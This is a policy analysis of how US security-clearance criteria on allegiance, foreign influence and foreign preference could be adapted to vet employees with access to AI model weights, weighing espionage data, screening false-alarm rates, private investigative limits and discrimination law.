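Many employees at AI developers are not US citizens, so much of Guideline C makes no sense for them. An Indian engineer in San Francisco who votes in Indian elections and hopes India wins the AI race is behaving like any other Indian citizen. If asked whether she prefers India to the United States, she would either give the obvious answer or lie.

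The passport rules don't work for an employee who isn't a US citizen, since she has no US passport to use. She has no US citizenship to renounce, and her employer learns nothing about how she treats model weights if she applies for Canadian citizenship. Foreign military service is harder to judge. A South Korean engineer may have served because his country required it, and a company that held this against him would be punishing him for obeying the law, but it could reasonably ask about current posts and reserve duties.

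The rules about conflicting service and concealment need very little rewriting for a company, and staff of any nationality can follow them equally well. A company can require staff in sensitive roles to declare any outside job, payment, shareholding or government talent program, and it can treat a deliberate omission as a serious breach in itself. It can also borrow the mitigating condition for approved activities, so that an engineer who wants to teach a summer course in Zurich gets permission first.

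The duty should probably cover domestic work too. If Zhisuan had been in Seattle, Google would have lost the same files. Applying the rule to everyone also avoids some of the suspicion that surrounded Ding's prosecution. In April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

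A foreign recipient can still make the damage worse, because an American court may be unable to collect from a company with no US assets. Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer whose organization campaigns against economic espionage, made this point in his *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). That is a good reason to look harder at a declared job in Shanghai than at one in Seattle, but not to exempt engineers from declaring the Seattle job.

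Lyons also told the senators that no law requires foreign organizations to disclose their state backing or their talent programs, so a technology company cannot know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a program linked to the Chinese military. An employer can partly close this gap by asking in the employment contract. Many people will answer honestly, including the engineer who advises a friend's startup in Singapore and never thought to mention it. Someone like Ding would give a false answer, which is much easier to prove than the theft of a trade secret and is reason enough to cut off access. But the company first has to discover that the answer is false, and if the second salary goes into a bank account in Beijing, it may have to wait for an outside tip, as Google did.

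## How well the three criteria predict betrayal

The US government has used criteria such as foreign relatives and outside jobs for decades, but hardly anyone has checked whether they help to tell future spies from everyone else. The most thorough attempt is a review that the consulting firm EASI Consult (2009) wrote for the government and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released in 2016. It covers the social science behind Guidelines A (allegiance), B (foreign influence), C (foreign preference) and L (outside activities).

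The reviewers examined the 2005 guidelines. Some of those rules, such as the one on foreign passports, no longer apply, but most of the conditions in Guidelines A and B remain in SEAD 4.

### Three levels of evidence

EASI Consult sorted the evidence by how directly it bears on a clearance decision. Level 1 evidence links the facts that investigators collect, such as a relative abroad, to actual security violations. Level 2 evidence links those facts to a state of mind that might lead to violations, such as a weak attachment to the United States. Level 3 evidence links such states of mind to behavior in general and comes mostly from people who never held a clearance.

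The only Level 1 evidence for Guideline A was a handful of case studies of known spies. The reviewers found no study that tested whether past allegiance issues predict later violations, or whether people without such issues go on to behave well. They found no Level 2 evidence, probably because researchers have little access to people who have supported sabotage or terrorism.

For the remaining level, Level 3, the reviewers relied on the theory of planned behavior. According to this theory, people mostly do what they intend, and their intentions depend on their attitude to the act, what they think others expect of them and whether they believe they can do it. Psychologists have tested the theory on cheating students, heavy drinkers and speeding drivers. In one study, students' intentions had a correlation of 0.52 with their dishonest behavior, where 1 would be a perfect match. Past behavior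 usually improved such predictions only a little, and it is most useful when neither the person nor the circumstances have changed.

This modestly supports asking what someone meant by an act and what has changed since, as the mitigating conditions already encourage adjudicators to do. But the reviewers acknowledged that none of these behaviors, such as copying an exam answer, closely resembles a security violation.

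The reviewers concluded that Guideline A has a stronger basis in policy than in data. A government can deny clearance to someone who has helped a saboteur without first proving that such people tend to do it again. The policy argument is weaker for the conditions that cover people who have only associated or sympathized with wrongdoers, and the reviewers thought evidence of a link to later violations would help there. There is no such evidence for these conditions, even though they need it most and come closest to judging opinions.

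### Zero applicants and 17 spies

Two figures in the review seem to show that Guideline A works very well. In a sample of 1,084 background investigations for high-level clearances, none found a significant allegiance issue. Of 37 Americans caught spying between 1990 and 2007, 17 (46 percent) had shown allegiance to another country or cause. The figure for spies comes from a 2008 study by Katherine Herbig, who has analyzed espionage cases for the Defense Department.

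The two figures are not comparable, mainly because the information behind them became available at different times. The figure for applicants reflects what investigators could find while vetting them. Herbig worked from material that became public after the spies were exposed, and someone who has spied for Cuba has obviously shown some allegiance to Cuba. Her study does not make clear whether the spies already had these allegiances when they received their clearances, or whether anyone could have noticed, so all 37 might have looked as clean as the 1,084 when they applied.

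There was also no control group. To find out whether allegiance issues set spies apart, researchers would have to look just as hard at loyal colleagues of similar age, background and job. Some of those colleagues would probably have awkward sympathies too. The reviewers knew of only one study that compared spies with matched non-spies, a 2003 dissertation. It covered drugs, debts, crime, alcohol and emotional problems, but not national ties.

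The reviewers still thought it plausible that spies have more allegiance issues than other people, and they are probably right. They also suggested that checks on existing clearance holders might have caught as many as 46 percent of these spies. That seems optimistic, because the evidence came out in criminal cases, and the checks would have had to find it while the spies were still hiding it. The reviewers added that the value of such checks also depends on how many loyal people they would flag, which nobody had measured.

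### Foreign ties and several identities

The evidence on foreign ties is somewhat better. Of the same 37 spies, 51 percent had business or professional connections abroad and 49 percent had foreign cultural ties. Either 58 or 41 percent had foreign relatives or close friends, depending on which of two tables in Herbig's study is right. Among the 1,084 applicants, only 7.6 percent had an important issue under Guideline B and fewer than 2 percent had any issue under Guideline C. The timing problem remains, since some spies may have made their foreign contacts after getting their clearances, or through their work.

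EASI Consult also reported that divided loyalties played a part in the decisions of 29 of the 37 spies. In a later update, Herbig counted only 30 people with that motive among 67 Americans who had begun spying since 1990. Unless she changed how she classified motives, EASI Consult's figure is probably too high.

Extremely few people with foreign ties are spies, even if many spies have such ties. Herbig estimated that fewer than 50 Americans were spying in any one year between 1950 and 2007. The reviewers guessed that many thousands of clearance holders have attachments abroad. As with Guideline A, they found no study that tested whether such attachments predict later violations.

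The reviewers did find research on dual citizens. In two surveys of naturalized Latino immigrants, 60 percent of dual citizens identified as Americans, compared with 73 percent of those who had only US citizenship. Dual citizens were also less likely to vote. The reviewers inferred that dual citizens are probably "somewhat more risky", but most dual citizens still identified as Americans, and not voting is very weak evidence that someone will betray secrets. Nothing in these surveys conflicts with the Security Executive Agent's 2017 decision to stop treating dual citizenship as disqualifying in itself.

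The most important finding for Guidelines B and C is that a strong tie to one country does not have to weaken a tie to another. A study of more than 5,000 immigrant teenagers in 13 countries measured how strongly they identified with their ethnic group and with their new country. The correlations ranged from -0.28 to 0.32, and many were close to zero. Mexican Americans with a stronger ethnic identity also tended to be more attached to the United States.

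Psychologists describe four ways of living with several identities. Some people blend them into a narrower one, such as Korean American, and others put one identity above the rest. Some switch between identities depending on where they are, like a child who speaks Greek at home and Dutch at school. Others combine them all and may see themselves as citizens of the world. The reviewers considered switching the hardest case for an adjudicator, because a person who is fully loyal at work may feel differently a few months later if the two countries they identify with come into conflict.

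Research on trade unions finds that workers can easily be loyal to both their union and their employer while the two get along, but feel they have to choose when relations turn hostile. By analogy, adjudicators are right to consider which country a person has ties to. But immigrants who experience discrimination tend to identify more with their ethnic group and less with their new country, so a screening program that treats Chinese-born engineers as suspects could weaken the attachment it is supposed to measure.

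The reviewers concluded that foreign attachments influence behavior and that the general approach of these guidelines is plausible. But if most people do not feel torn between their identities, the main use of Guideline B may be to find people whom someone else could force to choose between them. None of the research included people in jobs that require a clearance, and the reviewers accepted that a threat to someone's life could easily outweigh any effect of attachment that the research had found.

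### What later studies of spies add

Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*–2015, extended the data to 209 people. The 67 who began after 1989 are the most relevant to current policy. Many had more than one motive:

| Motive | People, out of 67 | Guideline that might have raised the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 37 | F (financial considerations), if there were debts |
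| Divided loyalties | 30 | A, B or C |
| Pleasing a friend, relative or handler | 22 | B, if that person was foreign |
| Anger at an employer or similar grievance | 20 | None directly |
| Recognition | 18 | None directly |
| Thrills | 5 | None directly |
| Coercion | 2 | B |

The last row raises a doubt about Guideline B. The judge in the mechanical engineer's case mainly feared that the engineer could be coerced through his parents, but coercion played a part in only two of the 67 cases. The guideline may keep most people who could be coerced from getting access, coerced spies may be harder to catch, or foreign services may usually get further with friendship, flattery and money than with threats. Herbig's data can't show which of these explains the low number, but they do suggest that an employer should worry at least as much about new friends who offer an employee gifts or money as about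 threats to the employee's parents.

Of the 67 spies, 23 (34 percent) were naturalized citizens, far more than their share of the population. Seventeen of these 23 had divided loyalties among their motives, compared with 13 of the 44 born in the United States. This supports the idea that origins matter, but a company that concentrated on foreign-born staff would have missed most of the spies. The native-born share, 66 percent, had hardly changed since Herbig's previous study, which found that 65 percent of spies since 1990 were native-born, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (2008).

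Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades without pay, out of sympathy with its revolution. A Cuban intelligence official recruited them and told Kendall to look for a job with access to secrets. Kendall joined the State Department as an analyst and received a Secret and then a Top Secret clearance. He was already a Cuban agent when he got these clearances, so the clearance process failed when it had its best chance to stop him.

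The danger with Benjamin Bishop arose late in his career. He was 59, a retired Army officer working as a contractor in Hawaii with a Top Secret clearance, when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference. He began an affair with her and gave her classified information. On the forms where he had to disclose foreign contacts, he changed her name to a masculine version. A check at hiring could not have found the relationship because it had not yet begun. EASI Consult likewise noted that in about a third of espionage cases, a particular event, often a bad experience at work, seems to have pushed the person toward spying.

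These studies are also an imperfect test of the guidelines because 29 of the 67 people held no clearance when they began. Some relied on an accomplice who had access, and others passed on unclassified information or what they remembered from an old job.

AI developers may learn more from a count that includes foreigners and commercial spies. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, identified 1,485 people who spied on the government or private organizations on American soil between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were born abroad, 583 were born in the United States and 12 had unknown origins. The foreign-born share, 60 percent, is high compared with the share in the US population, but it is what one would expect in a workforce that was 60 percent foreign-born if birthplace made no difference. Estimating the risk from foreign-born staff would require knowing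 how many people of each origin had access to something worth stealing.

### Consistency and bias

Even a criterion that predicts well is of limited use if two adjudicators apply it differently. When senior adjudicators at one workshop judged identical cases, they seem to have largely agreed. But GAO's *DOD Personnel* (2001), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that adjudicators had not consistently documented significant adverse conditions in actual Top Secret case files. Such gaps make it harder to check decisions for fairness and to learn from them, because nobody can test whether a concern predicted betrayal if the file does not mention it. The data are still a problem, and GAO has since recommended that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence set up a process for assessing how reliable agencies' clearance data are.

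Bias is hard to measure for a similar reason. RAND's *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* identified several ways in which it could enter:

- affinity bias, or favoring people who resemble oneself
- confirmation bias, or looking for evidence of what one already believes
- statistical discrimination, or judging individuals by the average of their group

RAND could not check for actual racial disparities because the government does not record applicants' race during the clearance process. RAND's later report, *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce*, noted that the wording of the forms and guidelines could contribute to bias. Statistical discrimination is particularly hard to separate from Guideline B (foreign influence), because assessments under it depend so much on which country is involved.

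The Navy made up for the missing data by matching clearance records with personnel records. Lo, Ciani and colleagues (2023) studied 976,858 sailors, Marines, civilian employees and contractors in *An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities*, which they believed was the first study of its kind. They found no conclusive differences by race, ethnicity or gender in denials and revocations, statements of reasons, suspensions of access or security incident reports, except that Native American women were more likely than white women to have at least one negative outcome.

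Lo and colleagues also compared the 551,352 active-duty and reserve members by region of birth and by whether they were US citizens at birth, and again found no differences. This is good evidence against widespread bias in the Navy's program, but weak evidence about how it treats applicants with parents in China. The researchers grouped birthplaces into regions as large as Asia, and an average that includes the Philippines and Japan can easily hide a problem for people born in China. They also had no birthplace data for contractors, the group whose contested cases go to DOHA. They did not examine which guidelines caused trouble for which groups, or whether some groups waited longer for a decision, but recommended that others study both questions.

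### A screen for 5,000 employees

Suppose an AI developer has 5,000 employees and 5 of them are disloyal, though nobody knows the real number. The company screens everyone for allegiance to another country or cause, and the screen catches 46 percent of the disloyal employees, matching Herbig's figure for caught spies. On average, it finds 2.3 of the 5.

The screen will also flag some loyal people. The true rate of allegiance issues could be above zero even though none were found among 1,084 applicants. If it were 0.28 percent, a sample of that size would still contain no cases about one time in twenty, so 0.28 percent is a reasonable upper bound. At that rate, the company would wrongly flag 14 of its 4,995 loyal employees, and about 1 in 7 flagged people would be disloyal.

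One in 7 would be an excellent result, but the company is unlikely to achieve it. The 1,084 were applicants for clearances, so nearly all were presumably US citizens, and people with an obvious problem may never have applied. A screen for an international research staff would probably flag many more people. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of loyal employees, only about 1 flagged person in 110 is disloyal. Screens based on foreign ties or origins do worse still:

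| Illustrative screen | Disloyal employees caught | Loyal employees flagged | Share of flagged people who are disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegiance, with 0.28 percent false alarms | 2.3 | 14 | 1 in 7 |
| Allegiance, with 5 percent false alarms | 2.3 | 250 | 1 in 110 |
| Foreign ties, catching 58 percent, with 7.6 percent false alarms | 2.9 | 380 | 1 in 130 |
| Everyone born or educated abroad, if they are 70 percent of staff | 5 at most | 3,495 or more | 1 in 700 at best |

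The results also depend on the invented number of disloyal employees. If there is only one, the share of flagged employees who are disloyal falls from 1 in 7 to about 1 in 31 for the best screen in the table. Both allegiance screens miss more than half of the disloyal employees, so a company that relaxed its access controls because everyone had passed would be worse off than before.

### The cost of false alarms

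At an AI developer, many of the people wrongly flagged would be foreign-born or foreign-trained researchers whom the company badly needs. According to Just Security, 38 percent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had done their undergraduate studies in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. China is also the main alternative destination for such researchers, and its government actively recruits them. A researcher who leaves because of a false alarm takes what they remember about training methods with them, so excessive suspicion could cause the loss of knowledge it was meant to prevent.

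The Justice Department's China Initiative shows how harmful false alarms can be when they lead to an arrest. The department launched it in November 2018 to combat economic espionage, but several of its best-known cases were about academics who had allegedly concealed links to Chinese institutions. Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of hiding a position in Beijing from NASA, but did not charge him with spying. His first trial ended without a verdict, and the judge acquitted him in September 2021. Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, was not charged with spying either, and prosecutors dropped their case against him in January 2022, a year after his arrest.

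The initiative also led to convictions, including that of a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aviation secrets. The department ended it in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who had reviewed it, said he had not found that prosecutors acted out of bias, but that grouping the cases under this name had helped create a harmful perception of bias. The failed prosecutions show that a concealed foreign tie, which the guidelines treat as serious, can be poor evidence of espionage. They do not give a false alarm rate that a company could use, because prosecutors chose these cases and had to meet a much higher standard of proof than an employer does.

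Defenders of screening can reply that a company should accept many false alarms to prevent a large enough loss. This argument is good if a flag leads to a closer review, but bad if it leads to dismissal. Suppose the theft of a leading model would cost the company $1 billion, and the screen flags 252 people, of whom 2 or 3 are disloyal. At $20,000 per person, reviewing all of them would cost about $5 million, which is worthwhile if the reviews lower the chance of a theft by about half a percentage point. If the company instead dismissed everyone flagged and each replacement cost $1 million, the chance of a theft would have to fall by about 25 percentage points to justify the cost.

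PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel security research center, studied two-stage reinvestigations, in which investigators turned to a second set of sources only if the first had produced unfavorable information. This approach saved substantial resources and missed very little unfavorable information. The result is encouraging, but it concerns unfavorable information in general and does not show that the method catches spies.

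A closer review can also do harm. If nearly all of the 252 employees have Chinese names, their colleagues will notice, and some of them may start looking for other jobs. The review also has to be able to clear people. It helps if the reviewer can learn something new, such as whether a foreign service has approached an engineer's parents. If the reviewer can only repeat the earlier questions, the two disloyal employees will give the same answers as before and the 250 loyal ones will remain under suspicion.

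## What government investigators can learn and a private employer cannot

Government investigators can often learn things that a person under review has not disclosed. Suppose an engineer needs a Top Secret clearance for a job with a defense contractor. For the past year, a company in Shenzhen has paid him $3,000 a month for advice, into a bank account there, which he does not plan to disclose. The government has several chances to find out. An AI developer that hired him would have fewer, although it would also see things that investigators do not.

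### The form and the interviews

The investigation starts with what the engineer discloses on the SF-86, the questionnaire for national security positions. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues' *Guide to Completing the Vetting Questionnaire* tells applicants to list all employment, including under-the-table work, any foreign bank account that they or their spouse have opened, and private trips abroad, even if their passport wasn't stamped. Applicants for a clearance also list their relatives, living or dead, including half-siblings and parents-in-law. The engineer therefore has to lie about the job, the account and probably his contact at the company. The government estimates that the form takes 150 minutes, but Walsh and colleagues warn that it can take many hours even for applicants who have gathered everything beforehand.

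Only people in sensitive positions have to answer Part C of the form's successor, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, according to a notice in the Federal Register. A nonprofit complained that the government had not updated its questions about foreign ties for decades, so applicants reported trivial contacts. OPM replied in its *Notice of Submission for a New Information Collection Common Form* (2023) that the new form shortens many reporting periods. Applicants also now report only foreign contacts whom they feel affection for or have obligations to, or who know something about them that could serve as leverage. This change is sensible because a list of 40 conference acquaintances mostly wastes an investigator's time, but applicants now have to judge for themselves which acquaintances matter.

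The engineer signs a release along with the form. It allows investigators to ask employers, schools, landlords, police forces, credit bureaus and shops about him. Under OPM's wording, these sources may answer "regardless of any previous agreement to the contrary", so a former employer that promised to keep quiet about why he left may still tell investigators. The release remains valid for as long as he needs the clearance. It does not oblige him to hand over passwords, and banks and doctors may want a separate release.

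An investigator then interviews the engineer about his answers, especially any gaps and contradictions. For a high-level clearance, investigators also talk to neighbors, colleagues and others who know him, including some he did not suggest. A former officemate might mention his "client in Shenzhen" without knowing he left it off the form.

### Cheap records and expensive conversations

Investigators also search records that the applicant does not control. DCSA (2025) publishes the prices that it charges other agencies for single checks, in effect since October 2026:

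| Check | Price |
|---|---|
| FBI fingerprint records | $10 |
| FBI investigation files | $24 |
| Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau to which banks report suspicious transactions | $10 |
| Citizenship and immigration records | $6 |
| Interpol | $6 |
| Interview with one person who knows the applicant | $424 |
| Enhanced interview with the applicant | $1,139 |

A company can copy the expensive parts of a clearance investigation, which are the interviews, because talking to people requires no special authority. An ordinary private employer can't get access to most of the cheaper parts, even if it is willing to pay more for them.

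These records might or might not expose the engineer. A US credit report would not show an account in Shenzhen, but if he moved the money to the US in unusual amounts, his American bank may have reported it. Investigators can also run federal record checks on his wife and immediate family. When the Defense Department finds a foreign connection, on the form or elsewhere, DCSA adds a foreign-risk review for $74. That review probably draws on information that no company can search.

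Intelligence files could be decisive. If the FBI already suspects that the Shenzhen company is a front for a foreign intelligence service, the payments no longer look like ordinary moonlighting. But a search that finds nothing shows only that no agency has recorded anything. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, was already a Cuban agent when he received his clearances.

### Eight months and $6,240

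DCSA charges the Defense Department $6,240 for a full high-level investigation with adjudication. Other agencies pay $5,890 and adjudicate the case themselves. Required work abroad adds $990. If DCSA were allowed to sell the service to a leading AI developer at the Defense Department's rate, investigating 300 people in sensitive roles would cost about $1.9 million, which the developer could easily afford.

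The wait would be harder to accept. ClearanceJobs, citing a DCSA presentation, reported that an initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor employee takes 243 days on average: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate it and 126 to adjudicate it. GAO found that average times for these clearances grew between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. Newer figures are hard to compare with older ones, which usually covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases. According to the Performance Accountability Council, the 82-day average for high-risk investigations in spring 2026 would have been 67 days by the old method.

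About 80 percent of people start work before their case is finished, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though the figure is rough because only about half of agencies supplied data. They start after a preliminary determination, which relies on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. An AI developer could similarly give new engineers work that does not involve model weights while it checks their references.

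### Polygraphs

Most agencies do not use polygraphs to vet people, but certain intelligence and law enforcement agencies require them for some positions (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026, *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions*). An applicant who refuses a required test normally cannot get a clearance. But Security Executive Agent rules bar an agency from acting against someone solely because of how an examiner reads the charts. The agency needs other significant information, such as an admission during the test.

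The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or even asking applicants or employees to take a lie detector test. One exception covers investigations of a specific loss, such as a theft or industrial espionage. The employer may then ask an employee to take a polygraph if the employee had access to the missing property and the employer has reasonable grounds for suspicion. The employer must first explain those grounds in writing, and it cannot dismiss the employee just for failing or refusing the test.

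An AI developer that discovered a theft of its weights could therefore ask a suspect to take a polygraph test, but it could not test everyone with access once a year. This may be its smallest disadvantage compared with government investigators, because polygraphs can miss spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

### Continuous vetting

Once the government has cleared someone, it enrolls them in continuous vetting. The system covers seven categories of information, according to Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, in *The Personnel Vetting Process*:

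- terrorism
- foreign travel
- suspicious financial activity
- criminal activity
- credit
- public records
- information specific to an agency, including its own eligibility records

If a check produces an alert, security staff review it, investigators follow up where necessary, and an adjudicator may reconsider the clearance. The Defense Department pays $7.90 per person per month for this, including adjudication. The service now includes Rap Back, through which the FBI reports new arrests of people whose fingerprints it already holds.

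The automated checks still depend on what people disclose in the questionnaire updates that have replaced periodic reinvestigations. Under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (April 22, 2026), contractor employees at every clearance level must submit an update every five years, counted from their last questionnaire rather than from their enrollment in continuous vetting. DCSA explained that current information makes the record checks more effective and helps investigators find people.

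The system produces more alerts than the government can resolve quickly. Alerts waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring quarter of 2026. About 984,000 contractor employees are enrolled, and an unresolved alert can keep one of them from moving to a new project. Their employers have no reliable estimate of how long a case will take. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, September 2026) reported that DCSA was gathering more information after employers complained. The Performance Accountability Council does not expect to move national security staff to the most complete version of the system until fiscal year 2028.

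Continuous vetting of the engineer with the client in Shenzhen might flag an undeclared trip or a large transfer to the United States, but it would not detect $3,000 arriving each month in a Chinese bank. A company that sets up its own alerts should expect similar gaps and will need staff to resolve them.

### What a lie costs

Anyone who knowingly falsifies or conceals a material fact on the government's form commits a felony and can go to prison for up to five years. Refusing to fill in the form, sign the release or meet the investigator normally ends the application. SEAD 4 allows mitigation for people who promptly correct their answers, or who held something back on a lawyer's advice and then cooperated fully.

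The government also gives current federal civilian employees a reason to tell the truth about drug use, misuse of computer systems and their associations by promising not to use truthful answers against them in a later criminal case. A company cannot make that promise for prosecutors, but it can promise not to punish an employee for reporting an awkward foreign contact.

Lying to a private employer about a second job is not usually a crime in itself, and in most cases the worst penalty is losing the job. Linwei Ding lied to Google's investigator about his other work, but his surviving convictions are for stealing trade secrets. Even so, an engineer who loses a job at an AI developer may forfeit shares worth more than a house, which may deter some people more than the remote prospect of prison.

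The larger difference is that the government is more likely to catch a false answer, because it can compare answers with tax, police and immigration records, and with earlier forms. This does not stop everyone. Benjamin Bishop, the contractor who gave classified information to his Chinese girlfriend, disguised her name on government forms despite the penalties.

A company can at least copy the government's rule on refusal. It can require people to fill out a form truthfully and sit for an interview before they get access to model weights, and it can give jobs without that access to people who decline.

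### The closest private substitutes

| Government input | Closest lawful private substitute | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | A company form with similar questions, within the limits of employment and privacy law | A criminal penalty for false answers |
| Interview with the applicant | An interview as a condition of access to the weights | Government records to compare the answers with |
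| Neighbors, colleagues and former employers | Reference calls, or a background check firm | The weight of an official request, since many former employers confirm only dates and job titles |
| Criminal records | Searches of court records | FBI fingerprint records, unless a law authorizes the check |
| Financial records | A credit report where state law allows it, and declarations of foreign income | Banks' reports of suspicious transactions |
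| Immigration and travel records | Proof of the right to work, and declared trips | Immigration files and records of border crossings |
| FBI and intelligence files | Sanctions lists, company registers and news searches in other languages | Whether a foreign service is behind a contact |
| Polygraph | A request to a suspect after a specific loss | Routine tests of applicants and staff |
| Continuous vetting | Repeated court searches, yearly declarations and the company's own logs | Alerts from government databases |

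Police forces across the country send fingerprints to the FBI. The FBI shares the resulting criminal records for hiring only where a federal law, or a state law that the Attorney General has approved, authorizes the check. Such laws cover some industries, but they do not seem to cover AI developers. A background check firm can search court records instead, but it usually searches by name and county, so it may miss an arrest in a town where the applicant spent one summer, or under a name that the applicant did not mention.

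Private employers have no equivalent of the government's counterintelligence files. A company can look up who owns the Shenzhen firm and whether the US government has sanctioned it. This is worth doing, because a search in Chinese could have uncovered Ding's startup. But a front company is designed to look ordinary in a public register. The FBI may choose to warn an employer about a particular person, but the employer has no right to have a name checked against those files.

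### What only the employer sees

If the engineer works for an AI developer, the company can learn things about him that a background investigator won't see unless somebody reports them. It can check its access logs to see whether he opened training code for a project that isn't his, and its code repository to see which files he changed or copied. His manager may have noticed that he is never available on Thursday evenings, when it is Friday morning in Shenzhen, and the company knows whether he declared any outside work this year.

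The employer also has this information much sooner. DCSA asks a contractor employee for a new questionnaire every five years, while a company can compare today's downloads with yesterday's. According to ClearanceJobs, contractors want DCSA to involve their security officers earlier when it follows up an alert, because the officers know whether the person still works there and how to reach them.

Agencies and defense contractors also monitor their own networks, so the clearance system can combine logs with government records, while an AI developer has only the logs. Logs do not capture a photograph taken of a screen or a method a researcher remembers, and they do little good if nobody reads them, as happened with Ding's uploads at Google. A developer that limits access to 300 people can monitor them more closely than Google could monitor its whole workforce.

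### Guideline B loses the most

Of the three guidelines, Guideline A (allegiance) is the one where a private employer is at the smallest disadvantage. Government investigators have no record that measures allegiance, and a company can also see much of what they could find, such as a conviction for political violence or a public post praising it.

Guideline C (foreign preference) loses more of its effectiveness when a private employer applies it. A company can require staff to declare outside jobs as easily as the government can, but rules against concealment work best when somebody can expose a false declaration. The government can check travel records, bank reports and what an officemate says about a client, though it can't normally see into a bank account in Shenzhen either. If the hidden job involves the company's files, the evidence may be in the company's own logs.

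Guideline B is the hardest to apply without government intelligence, because the best evidence of foreign influence is often information about what a foreign intelligence service is doing. The engineer may not know who is really paying him. If he declares the job honestly, his employer will learn the client's name and the fee, but perhaps not that the client passes his advice to an intelligence officer.

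The mechanical engineer with parents in China lost mostly on facts that a company could also have gathered, so secret files do not decide every case. They matter more in the rarer cases where a foreign service has already chosen its target, which are also the cases where an AI developer has the most to lose.

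## Employment, privacy and export law on private vetting

Even with better records, an AI developer would get less deference from courts than the government does. The Defense Department denies clearances under the president's authority to protect national security secrets, and under *Egan* judges will not review whether it judged the person correctly. A company that keeps an engineer away from its model weights is making an employment decision, much like refusing a promotion, so the engineer can sue and make the company defend its reasons.

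Courts treat government and private vetting most differently in discrimination cases. In *Foote v. Moniz* (2014), the D.C. Circuit considered the Energy Department's Human Reliability Program, which screens people who work with nuclear devices and materials. The department had refused to certify an applicant, who sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work. The court held that *Egan* barred judicial review of the refusal, because the government has a strong interest in keeping unreliable people away from nuclear devices. An AI developer could claim a similar interest in protecting its model weights, but a court could review that claim and reject it.

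The mechanical engineer with parents in China who lost his clearance case in July 2026 was a US citizen, and nobody had questioned his loyalty. He would therefore have a plausible discrimination claim if an AI developer had refused to hire him for the same reasons Judge Harvey gave.

### Citizenship and national origin

Citizenship is a person's current legal status. National origin is the country that a person or their ancestors came from, and naturalization does not change it. Different federal laws protect each.

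As of the end of April 2026, Section 1324b of Title 8 of the U.S. Code, *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*, prohibits employers with more than three employees from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire or fire. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents, but not people on work visas. Permanent residents lose this protection if they do not apply for naturalization within six months of becoming eligible.

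An AI developer that hires only US citizens for a sensitive role would therefore break the rule if it turned away an Iranian refugee, but not if it turned away a Canadian on a work visa. The Canadian may still have a claim under a civil rights law of 1866, now Section 1981 of Title 42, which some federal courts have applied to private employers that reject people for not being citizens.

Employers may prefer a US citizen over a noncitizen if the two are equally qualified. This does not allow a company to reserve a role for citizens, since doing so would also exclude noncitizens who are better qualified.

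Section 1324b covers hiring and firing but does not mention access. A developer that hires a permanent resident and then denies him access to the weights might not violate it, although a judge who finds a violation can order the employer to lift restrictions on an employee's assignments. Statutory fines are small, at $250 to $2,000 per person for a first violation before adjustment for inflation, but the total cost can be large. Facebook agreed to a $14 million settlement over its use of visas and green cards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch* (2022). The government had accused it of favoring visa holders over American workers, so a company risks liability for favoring noncitizens as well as for excluding them.

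Title VII prohibits employment discrimination by national origin and protects employees of any citizenship. It applies to pay, assignments and other conditions of work as well as to hiring and firing, so it covers access to model weights. In *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a citizenship requirement is not in itself discrimination by national origin, but can be if it has that purpose or effect. A rule against Chinese nationals is riskier than a rule that admits only US citizens, because it singles out one country. Senators Banks and Grassley asked AI developers which roles they closed to Chinese nationals, and a list of those roles could help a plaintiff in a discrimination suit.

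An employee can win under Title VII by showing that national origin was one motive among several. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, gives an example in its *Enforcement Guidance on National Origin Discrimination* (2016). An Indian American security guard harasses motorists and colleagues and ignores a warning. The company fires him, but its president has also said that it employs "too many" South Asians and that they might have links to terrorists. If the company would have fired him anyway, the guard cannot get his job or lost pay back, but he can still win a court order and his lawyer's fees. Similarly, an AI developer that fired an engineer for forbidden downloads could face an expensive lawsuit, even with logs of the downloads, if a manager had made remarks about Chinese staff.

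### Questions about relatives

A company that borrows Guideline B (foreign influence) would ask everyone the same questions about relatives abroad, but the answers would count against immigrants far more often than against people whose families have long lived in the United States. Title VII prohibits such a practice, even if the employer does not intend to discriminate, unless the employer shows that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even then, the employee can win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

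An AI developer has a fair argument for vetting the foreign ties of the few people who can copy its weights, but almost none for vetting its marketing staff. EASI Consult found no study that tested whether foreign attachments predict security violations, which weakens even the fair argument. An employee's lawyer would cite that gap and suggest tighter access controls instead.

Weighing an engineer's relatives by the country they live in is harder to defend than asking about them. The company would say that it was considering where his parents live, not where he comes from. He would reply that for most people born in China the two are the same. If a court agreed that the company was really judging his origin, the company could not argue business necessity, which Title VII does not allow as a defense to intentional discrimination.

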